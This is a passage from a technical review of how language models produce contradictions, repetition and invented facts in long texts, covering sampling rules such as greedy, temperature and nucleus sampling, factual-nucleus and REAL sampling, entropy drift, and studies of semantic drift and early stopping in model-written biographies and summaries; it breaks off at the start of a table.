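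This procedure produced a contradiction for 15.7% of GPT-4's sentences, 17.7% of ChatGPT's, 19.0% of Llama2-70B-Chat's and 22.9% of Vicuna-13B's. Each contradiction was between a sentence in the text and an alternative the model could have produced in the same place, not between two sentences in the text. The method detects arbitrary details, so it is closer to a test for confabulation. In 63% of ChatGPT's contradictions, both versions were false.

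Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, looked for contradictions within single long texts. They gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, and used another model, o4-mini, to find passages that conflicted and quote them. They sorted the errors into five categories with 19 subtypes:

- Timeline and plot, such as conflicting dates or effects without causes.
- Characterization, such as a character forgetting a past event or an established skill.
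- World-building, such as broken rules of magic or a city that changes location.
- Factual detail, such as changes in names, numbers or appearance. In one story, a man's blue eyes later become emerald.
- Narrative and style, such as an unexplained switch from "she" to "I".

Factual details and timelines caused the most errors overall. The rates varied widely between models, as did the length of the stories, many of which were much shorter than the prompts requested:

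| Model | Errors per 10,000 words | Average story length in words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 0.11 | 9,050 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.52 | 8,929 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 1,241 |
| Kimi K2 (September 2025 version) | 1.30 | 3,227 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.45 | 1,442 |
| LongAlign-13B | 3.66 | 1,624 |

These rates are probably too low. In a trial with 1,000 planted errors, the automated checker found 55%. Two professional novelists who read the same stories found fewer than a fifth, so human readers also easily miss contradictions in long fiction. The checker can also flag contradictions that aren't there. Li and colleagues give the example of a story that describes an opera house as now in ruins and also describes a night when it was full of life, but the second passage may be a flashback.

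The number of errors grew roughly in proportion to length, even though doubling the number of statements in a story roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could conflict. *ConWriter* (2026) found that some models made fewer errors relative to length in stories four times as long, but it cautions that this doesn't make long stories easier to write.

Li and colleagues also recorded how far into each story the conflicting passages appeared. For six of the seven subtypes they analyzed, the original fact came 20% to 24% of the way through on average, and the contradiction 34% to 49%. They describe contradictions as clustering between 40% and 60%, but only two of the seven averages fall in that range. If contradictions were placed at random after a fact at the 22% mark, their average position would be 61%. Either contradictions tend to follow fairly soon after the original fact, or the checker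 misses more of the distant ones.

In two Qwen3 models, the passages with errors had 12% and 19% higher entropy than the stories as a whole, meaning that the models spread their probability over more possible next tokens. We would expect this if some contradictions arise when a model has to guess a detail.

Switches of narrative viewpoint came, on average, 5% of the story's length after the text they conflicted with. Contradictions about dates and geography had the widest gaps, at about 30%. In a 9,000-word story, that is 2,700 words, more than fits in GPT-3's context window.

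## How the sampling rule affects repetition and invention

The rule for picking each token can greatly change a base model's text. In Dou and colleagues' tests, a penalty on repeated tokens turned GPT-3's worst setting into its best. The rule also affects how often the text is false, because rules that prevent loops do so by adding randomness, which leads to more invented details.

### Greedy decoding, temperature and nucleus sampling

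Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. If P(x) is the probability of token x given the text so far, then

next token = the x with the highest P(x)

Pure sampling draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, so a token with a probability of 5% comes up one time in 20.

Temperature, written T, changes the probabilities before the draw. The model computes a score u(x) for each token, and the program converts the scores into probabilities:

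P_T(x) = exp(u(x)/T) / Σ exp(u(y)/T), summing over every token y in the vocabulary

Sampling at temperature T raises each of the model's original probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favor the likely tokens, and as T approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, removes the unlikely tokens altogether. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proposed it as an improvement on top-k sampling, which keeps a fixed number of tokens. A fixed number is too small when hundreds of words would fit and too large when only one would. Nucleus sampling instead keeps the smallest set of likely tokens, V_p, whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales them:

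P′(x) = P(x) / Σ P(y), summing over the tokens y in V_p, if x is in V_p; otherwise P′(x) = 0

Suppose a model has reached the year in "Barack Obama was born in 1961" and, to keep the example small, gives probability to only five years. With made-up probabilities, the rules work out as follows:

| Rule | 1961 | 1962 | 1960 | 1963 | 1959 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling (T = 1) | 50% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
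| Temperature 0.5 | 76.9% | 12.3% | 6.9% | 3.1% | 0.8% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 52.6% | 21.1% | 15.8% | 10.5% | 0% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.6 | 71.4% | 28.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping et al., 2022) uses this sentence to show how one random choice can make a true statement false. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.9, a common setting, produces a wrong year 47% of the time, compared with 50% for pure sampling, because most of the wrong years are too probable to be cut. Greedy decoding gets the year right here only because the model gives 1961 the highest probability.

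The risk of error builds up over a text. If a passage contains ten facts and the model assigns a 90% probability to the correct token for each, pure sampling gets all ten right only 35% of the time.

Randomness does no harm where several continuations are acceptable. *REAL Sampling* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a model that has to name a film's writer but hasn't learned who it was with a model about to begin a new sentence. The model may spread its probability over many tokens in both cases, but most of those tokens are wrong only in the first. A sampling rule that uses only the probabilities cannot distinguish the two cases.

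### Why greedy text loops

Holtzman and colleagues tested the sampling rules on GPT-2 Large, a base model with about 0.8 billion parameters. They gave it short openings from web pages and generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each rule. A passage counted as repetitive if it ended with at least three copies of the same phrase. They also measured perplexity, which is low for predictable text. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step.

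| Text | Repetitive passages | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Greedy | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Top-k, k = 40, with temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.66% | 10.25 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |
| Pure sampling | 0.22% | 22.73 |

Loops form because each repetition of a phrase makes another more probable. Holtzman and colleagues found this effect for the vast majority of phrases they repeated in the model's input, including randomly chosen ones. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it cannot leave a loop once the loop's next token is the most probable one at every step.

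With random sampling, a model can break out of a repetition at any token. If each token of a ten-token phrase has a probability of 95%, the model repeats the whole phrase only about 60% of the time. But if further repetitions raise the probability of each token to 99.9%, it repeats the phrase about 99% of the time. Lowering the temperature makes high probabilities even higher, so a model sampled at a low temperature can also get stuck repeating itself.

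Looking more than one token ahead, as greedy decoding does not, fails to eliminate repetition. Beam search tracks several continuations and keeps those with the highest total probability, but it still ended in a loop in 29% of passages, and its output was even more probable than greedy text. People seldom write the most predictable word many times in a row, and Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this is because they avoid stating the obvious. If so, searching for the most probable text makes the output less like human writing, however good the model is.

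Pure sampling fails in the opposite way. Tens of thousands of tokens each have a very low probability, but together they come up often. If unsuitable tokens make up 1% of the probability at each step, a 100-token passage has a 63% chance of containing at least one. Once one appears, the model continues from it. Given a sentence about whales stranded in Western Australia, GPT-2 under pure sampling wrote about a "white-bat and umidauda migration", inventing a species. Nucleus sampling produced a more readable continuation, but it drifted from whales to birds.

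*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues, 2023) proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has some chance of appearing in real text at that point. This helps explain why the method avoids gibberish. It doesn't guarantee accuracy, because people could write "1962" after "born in" even when that year is wrong.

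### Measuring the effect on factual accuracy

Lee and colleagues measured the trade-off between repetition and invention directly in base models. Their test, FactualityPrompts, uses 8,000 true and 8,000 false statements as prompts, which average just under ten tokens. The statements come from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset of Wikipedia sentences that people paraphrased or altered. Each model continues the prompt for up to 150 tokens. The test skips generated sentences that contain a question mark or a word such as "I" or "we", or that name nothing specific, because they are unlikely to state a checkable fact.

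The first of its two measures uses named entities, such as people, places and dates:

named-entity error = entities that don't appear in the relevant Wikipedia article ÷ all entities in the output

A partial match counts, so "Obama" matches "Barack Hussein Obama II". The measure counts a true statement as an error if it names someone the article doesn't mention, and it misses false statements that wrongly combine names from the article.

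The second measure uses another model to judge whether a sentence from Wikipedia entails the output, meaning that the output must be true if the sentence is:

entailment ratio = outputs that a retrieved Wikipedia sentence entails ÷ all outputs

This ratio is a strict measure because any output that the retrieved sentences neither support nor contradict counts against the model. A low ratio therefore doesn't mean the remaining outputs are false.

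Lee and colleagues tested the measures against human fact-checks of 200 outputs. When one of the researchers checked the outputs, accuracy had a correlation of 0.81 with the entailment ratio and −0.77 with named-entity error. When they used the majority verdict of that researcher and two crowd workers, the correlations weakened to 0.47 and −0.46. The measures are more reliable for comparing models or sampling rules than for estimating what share of a text is false.

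They tested five base models trained on the same text, the largest being Megatron-Turing 530B. With true prompts, the results were:

| Parameters | Named-entity error, p = 0.9 | Named-entity error, greedy | Entailment ratio, p = 0.9 | Entailment ratio, greedy | Repetition, p = 0.9 | Repetition, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 63.7% | 48.6% | 0.9% | 8.4% | 0.6% | 59.1% |
| 357 million | 56.7% | 43.0% | 2.0% | 14.3% | 0.6% | 45.2% |
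| 1.3 billion | 52.4% | 39.9% | 2.9% | 12.9% | 0.2% | 33.1% |
| 8.3 billion | 40.6% | 28.1% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 0.1% | 19.4% |
| 530 billion | 33.3% | 20.9% | 11.8% | 31.9% | 0.1% | 15.9% |

For the 530-billion-parameter model, switching from nucleus sampling to greedy decoding cut named-entity error from 33.3% to 20.9% but raised repetition from 0.13% to 15.9%. The sampling rule mattered about as much as a very large change in size, since the 8.3-billion-parameter model with greedy decoding had a lower error than the model 64 times larger with nucleus sampling.

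Greedy decoding may produce fewer factual errors partly because it gets stuck in loops. When asked to continue a sentence about Michael Jordan, the largest model repeatedly wrote that the NBA is the most popular basketball league in the world. Text that keeps repeating one statement doesn't reach the less familiar facts that a model is more likely to get wrong.

Larger models were more accurate under both rules, whereas larger GPT-3 models gave fewer true answers on TruthfulQA. Lee and colleagues explain that TruthfulQA tests misconceptions, while their own prompts mostly call for specific facts, which larger models recall better. Larger models also looped less under greedy decoding, although most of the improvement came before 8.3 billion parameters. Holtzman and colleagues had doubted that larger models would solve looping, and the 530-billion-parameter model still looped, though much less.

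Some errors also occurred under greedy decoding, where random sampling could not have caused them. The largest model credited the novel *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks, who writes similar books. It also stated that the actor Samuel Witwer's father is a Lutheran minister, which Lee and colleagues classed as a fabrication.

### The effect of a false prompt

False prompts made the output less accurate. With nucleus sampling, the largest model's named-entity error rose from 33.3% on true prompts to 40.5% on false ones, and with greedy decoding from 20.9% to 28.0%. Under nucleus sampling, the gap was 4 percentage points for the smallest model and 7 for the largest. Lee and colleagues suggest that larger models follow the prompt more closely, including its mistakes.

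One prompt described the American comedy *Modern Family* as a Dutch sitcom. Under greedy decoding, the largest model continued that it was the first Dutch series produced in HD and named a Dutch broadcaster as its producer. These details are a reasonable continuation of the prompt, but the test counts them as errors because an article about the real series is unlikely to mention a Dutch broadcaster. Sometimes the model contradicted the prompt instead. Given a statement that obesity and endometrial cancer are unrelated, it called obesity a risk factor in its next sentence and denied this in the one after.

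### Reducing randomness within each sentence

Lee and colleagues proposed a compromise called factual-nucleus sampling. They reasoned that randomness does less harm at the start of a sentence, where almost any grammatical opening can lead to a true statement. By the time a sentence reads "Samuel Witwer's father is", few continuations are true. Their rule therefore lowers p with each token:

p_t = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1))

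Here t is the token's position in the sentence, λ sets how fast the value falls from p, and ω is a minimum that stops the rule from becoming greedy decoding. The value returns to p at the start of each new sentence. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, it goes 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, until it reaches the minimum of 0.3 at the twelfth token.

If each word is one token, the year in "Barack Obama was born in 1961" is the sixth token, where p is 0.531. With the probabilities from the earlier example, only 1961 and 1962 remain as candidates, and the chance of a wrong year falls from 47% to 29%. If the year came one token later, p would be 0.478 and only 1961 would remain.

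Lee and colleagues tested the rule mainly on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. They measured diversity as the share of four-token sequences that were distinct across ten continuations of the same prompt. Ten greedy continuations are identical, so greedy decoding can score only about 0.1 at best. The results with true prompts were:

| Rule | Named-entity error | Entailment ratio | Repetition | Diversity |
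|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 2.9% | 0.2% | 0.88 |
| Factual-nucleus, λ = 0.9, ω = 0.7 | 46.2% | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.78 |
| Factual-nucleus, λ = 0.9, ω = 0.3 | 42.1% | 10.1% | 7.1% | 0.55 |
| Factual-nucleus, λ = 0.5, ω = 0.3 | 41.0% | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.47 |
| Greedy | 39.9% | 12.9% | 33.1% | 0.05 |

With ω = 0.3 and λ = 0.9, factual-nucleus sampling achieved most of greedy decoding's gain in accuracy with about a fifth of its repetition, but diversity fell from 0.88 to 0.55. At the same level of diversity, it made fewer errors than lowering p for the whole text. When p was neither reset for each sentence nor kept above a minimum, repetition was 30.7%, nearly as high as under greedy decoding.

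The paper's best result, a named-entity error of 14.5% for the 530-billion-parameter model, came more from extra training than from the sampling rule. Lee and colleagues trained the model further on Wikipedia, adding the article's title to the start of every sentence and training only on the second half of each sentence. With ordinary nucleus sampling, this cut the error from 33.3% to 18.3% and diversity from 0.90 to 0.68. Switching to factual-nucleus sampling then lowered the error to 14.5% and diversity to 0.33.

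A token's position is only a rough guide to the risk of error. Chang and colleagues instead estimated how much of a model's uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. They compared Pythia models of different sizes on the same text. If larger models are much more certain about the next token, the smaller model is probably missing a fact, but if all sizes are equally uncertain, many continuations are probably acceptable. They trained a 70-million-parameter model to predict this pattern and estimate how uncertain an infinitely large model would be. Their rule, REAL sampling, then sets

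p = exp(−excess uncertainty / T)

where the excess is the model's predicted uncertainty minus that of the infinitely large model, and T here controls how strongly the rule reacts. With no excess, p is 1 and nothing is cut. With T = 2, an excess of 1 lowers p to 0.61.

On FactualityPrompts, REAL sampling made the base model Pythia 6.9B more accurate than nucleus sampling did at the same diversity, and it also helped OPT-6.7B. Human judges compared continuations of 100 true prompts and rated REAL sampling more factual in 26% of cases and nucleus sampling more factual in 20.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their preference for REAL sampling's overall quality was significant. With every rule in the study, greater diversity still came with lower accuracy. Chang and colleagues point out that some of the diversity consists of hallucinations, so a rule that removes them will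 also make the text less varied.

### How uncertainty changes over a long output

Lee and colleagues' outputs were at most 150 tokens long, too short to show whether a sampling rule keeps working over several pages. Research on longer text mostly tracks the model's uncertainty. The surprise of a token is −log₂ P(x), measured in bits, so an unlikely token has a high surprise. Entropy is the average surprise of a token drawn from the model's own probabilities:

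H = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

For the five birth years, the entropy H is 1.92 bits, the same uncertainty as a choice among about 3.8 equally likely years. If the model gave 1961 a probability of 100%, H would be zero.

A model's log loss, which training minimizes, is the average surprise of human text under the model. If the model's output resembled human writing, its entropy per token would stay close to its log loss throughout the text. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) found that GPT-2's entropy instead rose as it continued passages of news articles, based on hundreds of continuations generated with pure sampling. The model's uncertainty was equivalent to choosing between 23.7 equally likely words on human text, and had risen to 61.2 by the 700th token of its own text.

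Good next-token prediction doesn't rule out such drift, because an error too small to matter in one step can ruin a long text. Braverman and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that writes perfectly except for a small chance at each token of switching permanently to random words. If the chance is one in 1,000, the model still predicts human text almost perfectly, but 63% of its 1,000-token outputs will have turned into gibberish by the end.

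Depending on the sampling rule, a long text can drift toward repetition or toward incoherence. *Mirostat* (Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 900-token texts from the smallest GPT-2, a model with 117 million parameters. When sampling was restricted to a few likely tokens, average surprise fell as the text grew and repetition increased, which the paper calls the boredom trap. When nearly all tokens were allowed, surprise rose and the text became incoherent, which it calls the confusion trap. Some settings in between kept surprise fairly steady, as it is in human text. The curves average only ten samples per setting from a single prompt, so they show the two directions of drift more reliably than the exact settings that produce them.

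The prompt described the mathematicians Claude Shannon and Alan Turing meeting in 1943. With nucleus sampling at p = 0.4, one continuation ended by repeating a sentence about a German cipher and averaged 1.5 bits of surprise. At p = 1, another moved on to the Birmingham City Police and an extradition to Bavaria, and averaged 6.3 bits. The human-written continuation averaged 5.3 bits.

Low-surprise text could still be inaccurate. In a second continuation, sampled tightly at p = 0.4, Shannon went to Moscow in 1943 to meet the director of the NSA, an agency founded in 1952. The text began to loop within the same few lines.

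Basu and colleagues designed an algorithm called Mirostat to avoid both repetition and incoherence. After each token, it compares the token's surprise with a target. It allows more candidates for the next token if the surprise is too low and fewer if it is too high. This kept average surprise near the target for the whole 900 tokens. In a test with 43 people, texts with an average surprise of about 3 bits got the best ratings for fluency, coherence and quality, though neither this test nor the 900-token one checked facts. Nucleus sampling did about as well when its text had the same average surprise, so Mirostat's advantage is that it holds the level steady without trial and error.

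### Whether larger models drift less

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, repeated the comparison of entropy and log loss on much larger base models. They tested Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs under pure sampling for up to 1,024 tokens, half the length of GPT-3's context window. Log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, while the entropy of generated text kept rising.

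Larger models drifted almost as much as smaller ones. Cao and colleagues fitted a curve in which the gap between entropy and log loss is proportional to the number of parameters raised to some exponent. For articles and stories, the exponent was about 0 in Llama 2 and Pythia, the families closest to GPT-3, so the gap was about the same at every size. In Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 it was about −0.13, so a tenfold increase in size cut the gap by about a quarter. Size helped more with code, where the same increase cut the gap by about 37% in the older families and 55% in the newer ones.

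Cao and colleagues offer an explanation based on rare tokens. In their simplified model, generation goes well until the program picks a token that appeared only once in training, after which the text derails. This is a form of exposure bias, the mismatch between training on human text and generating from the model's own. The chance of picking such a token falls with the number of training examples, m, in proportion to

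m^(1/α − 1)

where α describes how quickly word frequencies fall from the most common word to the rarest. In ordinary text α is close to 1, so the power is close to 0 and more data barely helps, because a larger training set keeps introducing new rare words. In the code dataset α was 1.5, so ten times as much data would cut the chance by more than half. These predictions are close to the measured results, but with only three datasets the match could be partly a coincidence.

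If larger models drift at about the same rate, they should need about the same correction, and Cao and colleagues found that the temperature at which entropy matched log loss was similar across sizes. But every temperature below 1 increased log loss, because the model gave less probability to some of what people wrote. In the birth-year example, a temperature of 0.5 lowers the probability of 1959 from 5% to 0.8%, raising its surprise from 4.3 to 7.0 bits. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 excludes 1959 entirely. This improves a sentence about Obama, but the same rule also excludes unusual words that would have been correct.

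Instruction tuning similarly lowered entropy but raised log loss, and the largest instruction-tuned models had too little entropy rather than too much. This helps explain why such models can write long, coherent answers even though their base models drift.

The trade-off may be avoidable. Cao and colleagues proved that a program could match entropy to log loss without increasing log loss if it could predict how uncertain the rest of the text would become after each possible next token. The program would favor tokens that lead to stable text, even rare ones. Their procedure needs a separate predictor for every candidate token at every position, each trained on many sampled continuations, so they describe it as impractical.

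## Where in a long text the errors fall

Most studies that divided long texts into claims, checked each one, and looked at the order of the results found that false claims tend to come later than correct ones. We would expect this because a base model becomes less certain as it continues its own output. But uncertainty is often harmless, so researchers have to check the claims themselves to see where the errors fall.

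### Asking for more facts than exist

Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, deliberately made base models run out of facts. Each of the 95 prompts in their main test introduces a list of 25 items, as in "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", and ends with "1." to start the list. None of the real lists has more than 15 entries, and the answers are common knowledge. The researchers tested Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and models from the OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, mostly using greedy decoding. They labeled each item as correct or hallucinated the first time it appeared, and as repeated after that.

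One prompt asked for 25 planets in our solar system. The model listed the eight planets and then added Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno. These are real objects, but astronomers don't class them as planets, so they count as hallucinations. The remaining 12 entries repeated the last four names. After the 25th entry, the model wrote the prompt again and restarted the list.

Nearly all of Pythia 12B's lists followed this order of correct answers, then inventions, then repetitions. To measure how common the order was, Ivgi and colleagues gave each item a number f: 3 if it was correct, 2 if hallucinated and 1 if repeated. Their ShiftScore is the share of neighboring pairs in which the number stays the same or falls. For a list of n items,

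ShiftScore = (number of pairs with fᵢ₊₁ ≤ fᵢ) ÷ (n − 1)

The planets list has 24 such pairs out of 24, so it scores 1. The paper prints the formula with ≥ instead of ≤, which must be a mistake, because a list in reverse order would then score 1.

The researchers compared each list's score with the average of 1,000 random reorderings. They did this for 14 base models in three settings, one of which used random sampling instead of greedy decoding. In every case, the probability of such a difference arising by chance was below one in 100 million.

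Part of this result follows from how the labels are defined. An item counts as a repetition only if it has appeared before, so repetitions come late in any list, and a comparison that shuffles the labels freely ignores this constraint. The definitions don't require correct answers to come before invented ones, so that part of the pattern is more informative.

The order is less regular in ordinary prose. Llama 3 8B began a biography of the actress Elsa Pataky with mostly correct claims about her films, then gave her a role in a series she wasn't in. It then stated her husband, birth date and birthplace correctly before inventing her parents and two older brothers. After that, it mostly repeated earlier claims, at first in new words and later verbatim.

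Repetition also sets in gradually. Ivgi and colleagues divided the number of different tokens in a text by its length. In Wikipedia passages of up to 512 tokens, this ratio almost always stayed above 0.6. In biographies from the weaker models, it fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens, meaning that more than half the tokens were repeats. The ratio was slightly higher in Llama 3 8B's biographies, but it also kept falling as they grew longer.

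### Larger models invent more and repeat less

Larger Pythia models repeated themselves less than smaller ones and gave more correct answers, but also more invented ones. Longer training had a similar effect. After 2 to 4 billion tokens of training, Pythia 6.9B mainly repeated itself, while later checkpoints increasingly produced new items, both true and false.

This could mean that larger models write more of everything except repetitions. Ivgi and colleagues therefore tried prompts about people and things that don't exist, such as a list of 25 manga by the fictitious artist Haru Tanemura, where no item can be correct. None of the models declined to answer. Invented answers made up about 15% of the output of Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters and more than 30% for larger ones, while the share of repetitions fell.

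Sampling at a higher temperature, or with a higher cutoff for nucleus sampling, likewise led to fewer repetitions and more hallucinations, in line with Lee and colleagues' results. Instruction tuning had the same effect on average. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B was an exception because it often ended its lists early and so produced fewer items of every kind, but the share of hallucinations among its items rose slightly.

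A prompt for 25 planets encourages false answers, so the researchers also removed the number so that the models could stop once they had listed the true answers. The same trends remained, and the models still rarely stopped or changed the subject. In another test, the researchers showed base models three short lists that ended when the answers ran out, including one with the two moons of Mars. Pythia and OLMo stopped only slightly more often. Llama 2 and especially Llama 3 often moved on to a new list, but the share of hallucinated items still increased with model size.

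Ivgi and colleagues describe repetition and hallucination as "fallback behaviors", which a model produces when it lacks the knowledge to continue correctly. In their account, weak models repeat themselves and stronger ones invent plausible content, but within a single long output, a model moves from invention to repetition. GPT-3 is larger than any of the models they tested, so if this trend holds, we would expect it to invent more before it starts to loop. That may be worse for readers, because invented facts are harder to notice than loops.

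### Measuring drift in biographies

Semantic drift is the tendency of a text to begin with correct claims and continue with incorrect ones. *Know When To Stop* (Spataru, Hambro and colleagues, 2024) measured it in biographies of 500 people written by the base model Llama 2 70B. Given the prompt "This is a Wikipedia article about" and the person's name, the model wrote up to 500 tokens using nucleus sampling. The biographies were scored with FActScore, which splits a text into atomic claims, each carrying one piece of information, and checks them against Wikipedia. The average biography had 44 claims, of which 45% were correct.

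Their drift score looks for the point that best separates a mostly correct beginning from a mostly false remainder. For a text of N claims,

drift score = the highest value, over all k, of ½ × (correct claims among the first k ÷ k + false claims among the rest ÷ (N − k))

Suppose a text has ten claims, with 1 for correct and 0 for false, in the order 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. The most promising places to split it are:

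| Split after claim | Correct before the split | False after the split | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 of 2 | 6 of 8 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 3 of 3 | 6 of 7 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 3 of 4 | 5 of 6 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 0.83 |

The best split comes after the third claim, so the third claim is the drift point and the drift score is 0.93. A text whose correct claims all came before its false ones would score 1.

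Llama 2 70B's biographies had an average score of 0.78, or 0.80 without those that were entirely correct or entirely false. These scores overstate the drift, because choosing the best split produces high scores even when the errors are spread evenly. For example, the order 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, where 1 is a correct claim and 0 a false one, shows no drift. But a split after the first claim has one correct claim out of one before it and six false claims out of nine after it, for a score of 0.83. Most biographies open with an easy claim, such as the person's occupation, and a biography with 20 correct claims out of 44, which is close to the average, scores at least 0.78 whenever its first claim is correct.

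One remedy is to require a minimum number of claims on each side of the split. With a minimum of three, the evenly spread example's score drops to 0.58, while the first example's stays at 0.93. Spataru and colleagues tried minimums of up to five and report that the scores changed little. With a minimum of three, 45% of the biographies still scored above 0.75.

They also ran a permutation test, which addresses the problem more directly. They took the roughly 40% of biographies that scored at least 0.75, shuffled the order of the correct and false labels in each one 1,000 times, and recalculated the score each time. Each shuffled version is also scored at its best split, so choosing the split favors the shuffled versions as much as the original. If the original scores higher than almost all of them, its order is unlikely to be due to chance.

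The paper's appendix reports that on average less than 0.02% of the shuffles scored as high as the original, while the main text gives a probability below 0.02, or 2%. Either figure is far below what random order would produce. If none of the 500 biographies drifted, these probabilities would be spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and even the lowest 40% would average about 20%. So the test is good evidence of drift in about 40% of the biographies, though not in all of them.

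Drift often started early. In 37% of the biographies, the drift point fell within the first 10% of the claims, which is the first four or five in a typical text. Fewer than 7% had ten correct claims before the first false one. The method tends to place the best split near one end of a text, because a short segment can easily be all correct or all false. However, more drift points fell in the first 10% than in the last 10%, and the peak at the beginning remained when the researchers required a minimum number of claims on each side of the split.

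In one biography, Llama 2 70B correctly identified Queen Suthida of Thailand as a former flight attendant, then repeated the pattern with false claims that she was a former actress, model, beauty queen, Miss Thailand, Miss Universe and Miss World. It gave one correct fact about a man named Steve Cummins before inventing a career with four rugby clubs. A biography of the actor Matthew Perry contained a subtler error, stating that he attended the University of Southern California, where he had planned to enroll but didn't.

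Drift also varied with how well known the person was. The scores for very well-known people clustered around a single middle value, while those for obscure people tended to fall into a high group and a low group. Spataru and colleagues suggest that the model has either learned a few facts about an obscure person, which it states before drifting, or learned so little that it mixes true and false claims from the start.

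They repeated the measurement on other models, including several instruction-tuned ones:

| Model | Type | Claims per biography | Correct claims | Drift score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Base | 35 | 34.8% | 0.763 |
| Llama 2 13B | Base | 33 | 39.4% | 0.768 |
| Llama 2 70B | Base | 44 | 44.6% | 0.781 |
| Falcon-7B | Base | 42 | 24.6% | 0.768 |
| Falcon-40B | Base | 49 | 25.9% | 0.774 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | Instruction-tuned | 51 | 41.7% | 0.771 |
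| text-davinci-003 | Instruction-tuned | 58 | 38.1% | 0.772 |
| GPT-3.5 | Instruction-tuned | 68 | 46.0% | 0.795 |
| GPT-4 | Instruction-tuned | 48 | 53.5% | 0.781 |

The share of correct claims more than doubles from Falcon-7B to GPT-4, but the drift scores barely change. Spataru and colleagues conclude that all these models drift. They may be right, but a score that comes out at about 0.8 for so many kinds of text is poorly suited to comparing models, and they report a permutation test only for Llama 2 70B.

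### Stopping before the errors

If the later claims are less accurate, ending a text sooner should raise its factual precision, the share of its claims that are correct. To estimate how much a good stopping rule could achieve, Spataru and colleagues first tried an "oracle" that cuts each biography at its drift point. No real program could do this, because finding the drift point requires knowing which claims are correct.

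They then tested two practical rules. One ends the text as soon as the end-of-text token is among the model's five or ten most likely next tokens. The other generates three more biographies of the same person and checks how well each sentence of the original matches the most similar sentence in each of them. It stops when the mismatch has risen by more than a set percentage since the first sentence. Averaged over all 500 biographies, the results were:

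| Stopping rule | Claims kept | Precision of kept claims | Precision of removed claims | Share of correct claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9 | 44.6% | – | 100% |
| Oracle | 10.0 | 81.7% | 33.6% | 41.8% |
| End-of-text token in top 5 | 14.5 | 58.0% | 38.0% | 42.7% |
| End-of-text token in top 10 | 5.4 | 70.3% | 41.1% | 18.9% |
| Mismatch up by more than 70% | 17.7 | 64.8% | 31.0% | 58.4% |
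| Mismatch up by more than 50% | 13.4 | 67.6% | 34.4% | 46.3% |
| Mismatch up by more than 30% | 9.7 | 70.2% | 37.3% | 34.7% |

The oracle raised precision from 44.6% to 81.7%, but it removed more than half of the correct claims. Its result also exaggerates the drift, for the same reason the drift score does. Cutting the evenly spread example after its first claim would give 100% precision, even though its later claims are no less accurate than its earlier ones.

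The practical rules don't have this problem, because they don't use information about which claims are correct. Under the rule based on the end-of-text token being among the ten most likely next tokens, the first five or so claims were 70% correct and the rest 41%. The later part of a biography was therefore much less accurate, but it still contained a good deal of correct information.

Comparing samples worked better than watching for the end-of-text token. When both rules kept 13 or 14 claims, precision was 67.6% with sample comparison and 58.0% with the end-of-text rule, but comparing samples took about ten times as much computation. The extra samples could also improve a biography without shortening it much. Generating five versions of each sentence and keeping the one that best matched the other samples raised precision to 53.3%, with 40 claims per biography. Letting the model send a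 single question to a separate question-answering system made no difference to precision.

Early stopping is most useful where a false statement does more harm than a missing one, as in medical advice. A program can also keep a doubtful claim but make it vaguer. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) includes a prompt that gives a model one claim and a confidence score from 0 to 100, with instructions to remove or generalize any uncertain detail. For example, the model might replace an exact date with a decade.

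### Later errors in summaries and other texts

A biography written from memory may get worse because the model runs out of things it knows. A summary has a source document to draw on throughout, but Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, found a similar decline. They asked four instruction-tuned models to summarize Wikipedia articles of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The long summaries ran from 200 words for the shortest articles to 2,000 for the longest. The researchers divided each summary into fifths and used another model to score, from 0 to 1, how strongly the source supported each claim. Some of the average scores were:

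| Model | Length of article | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
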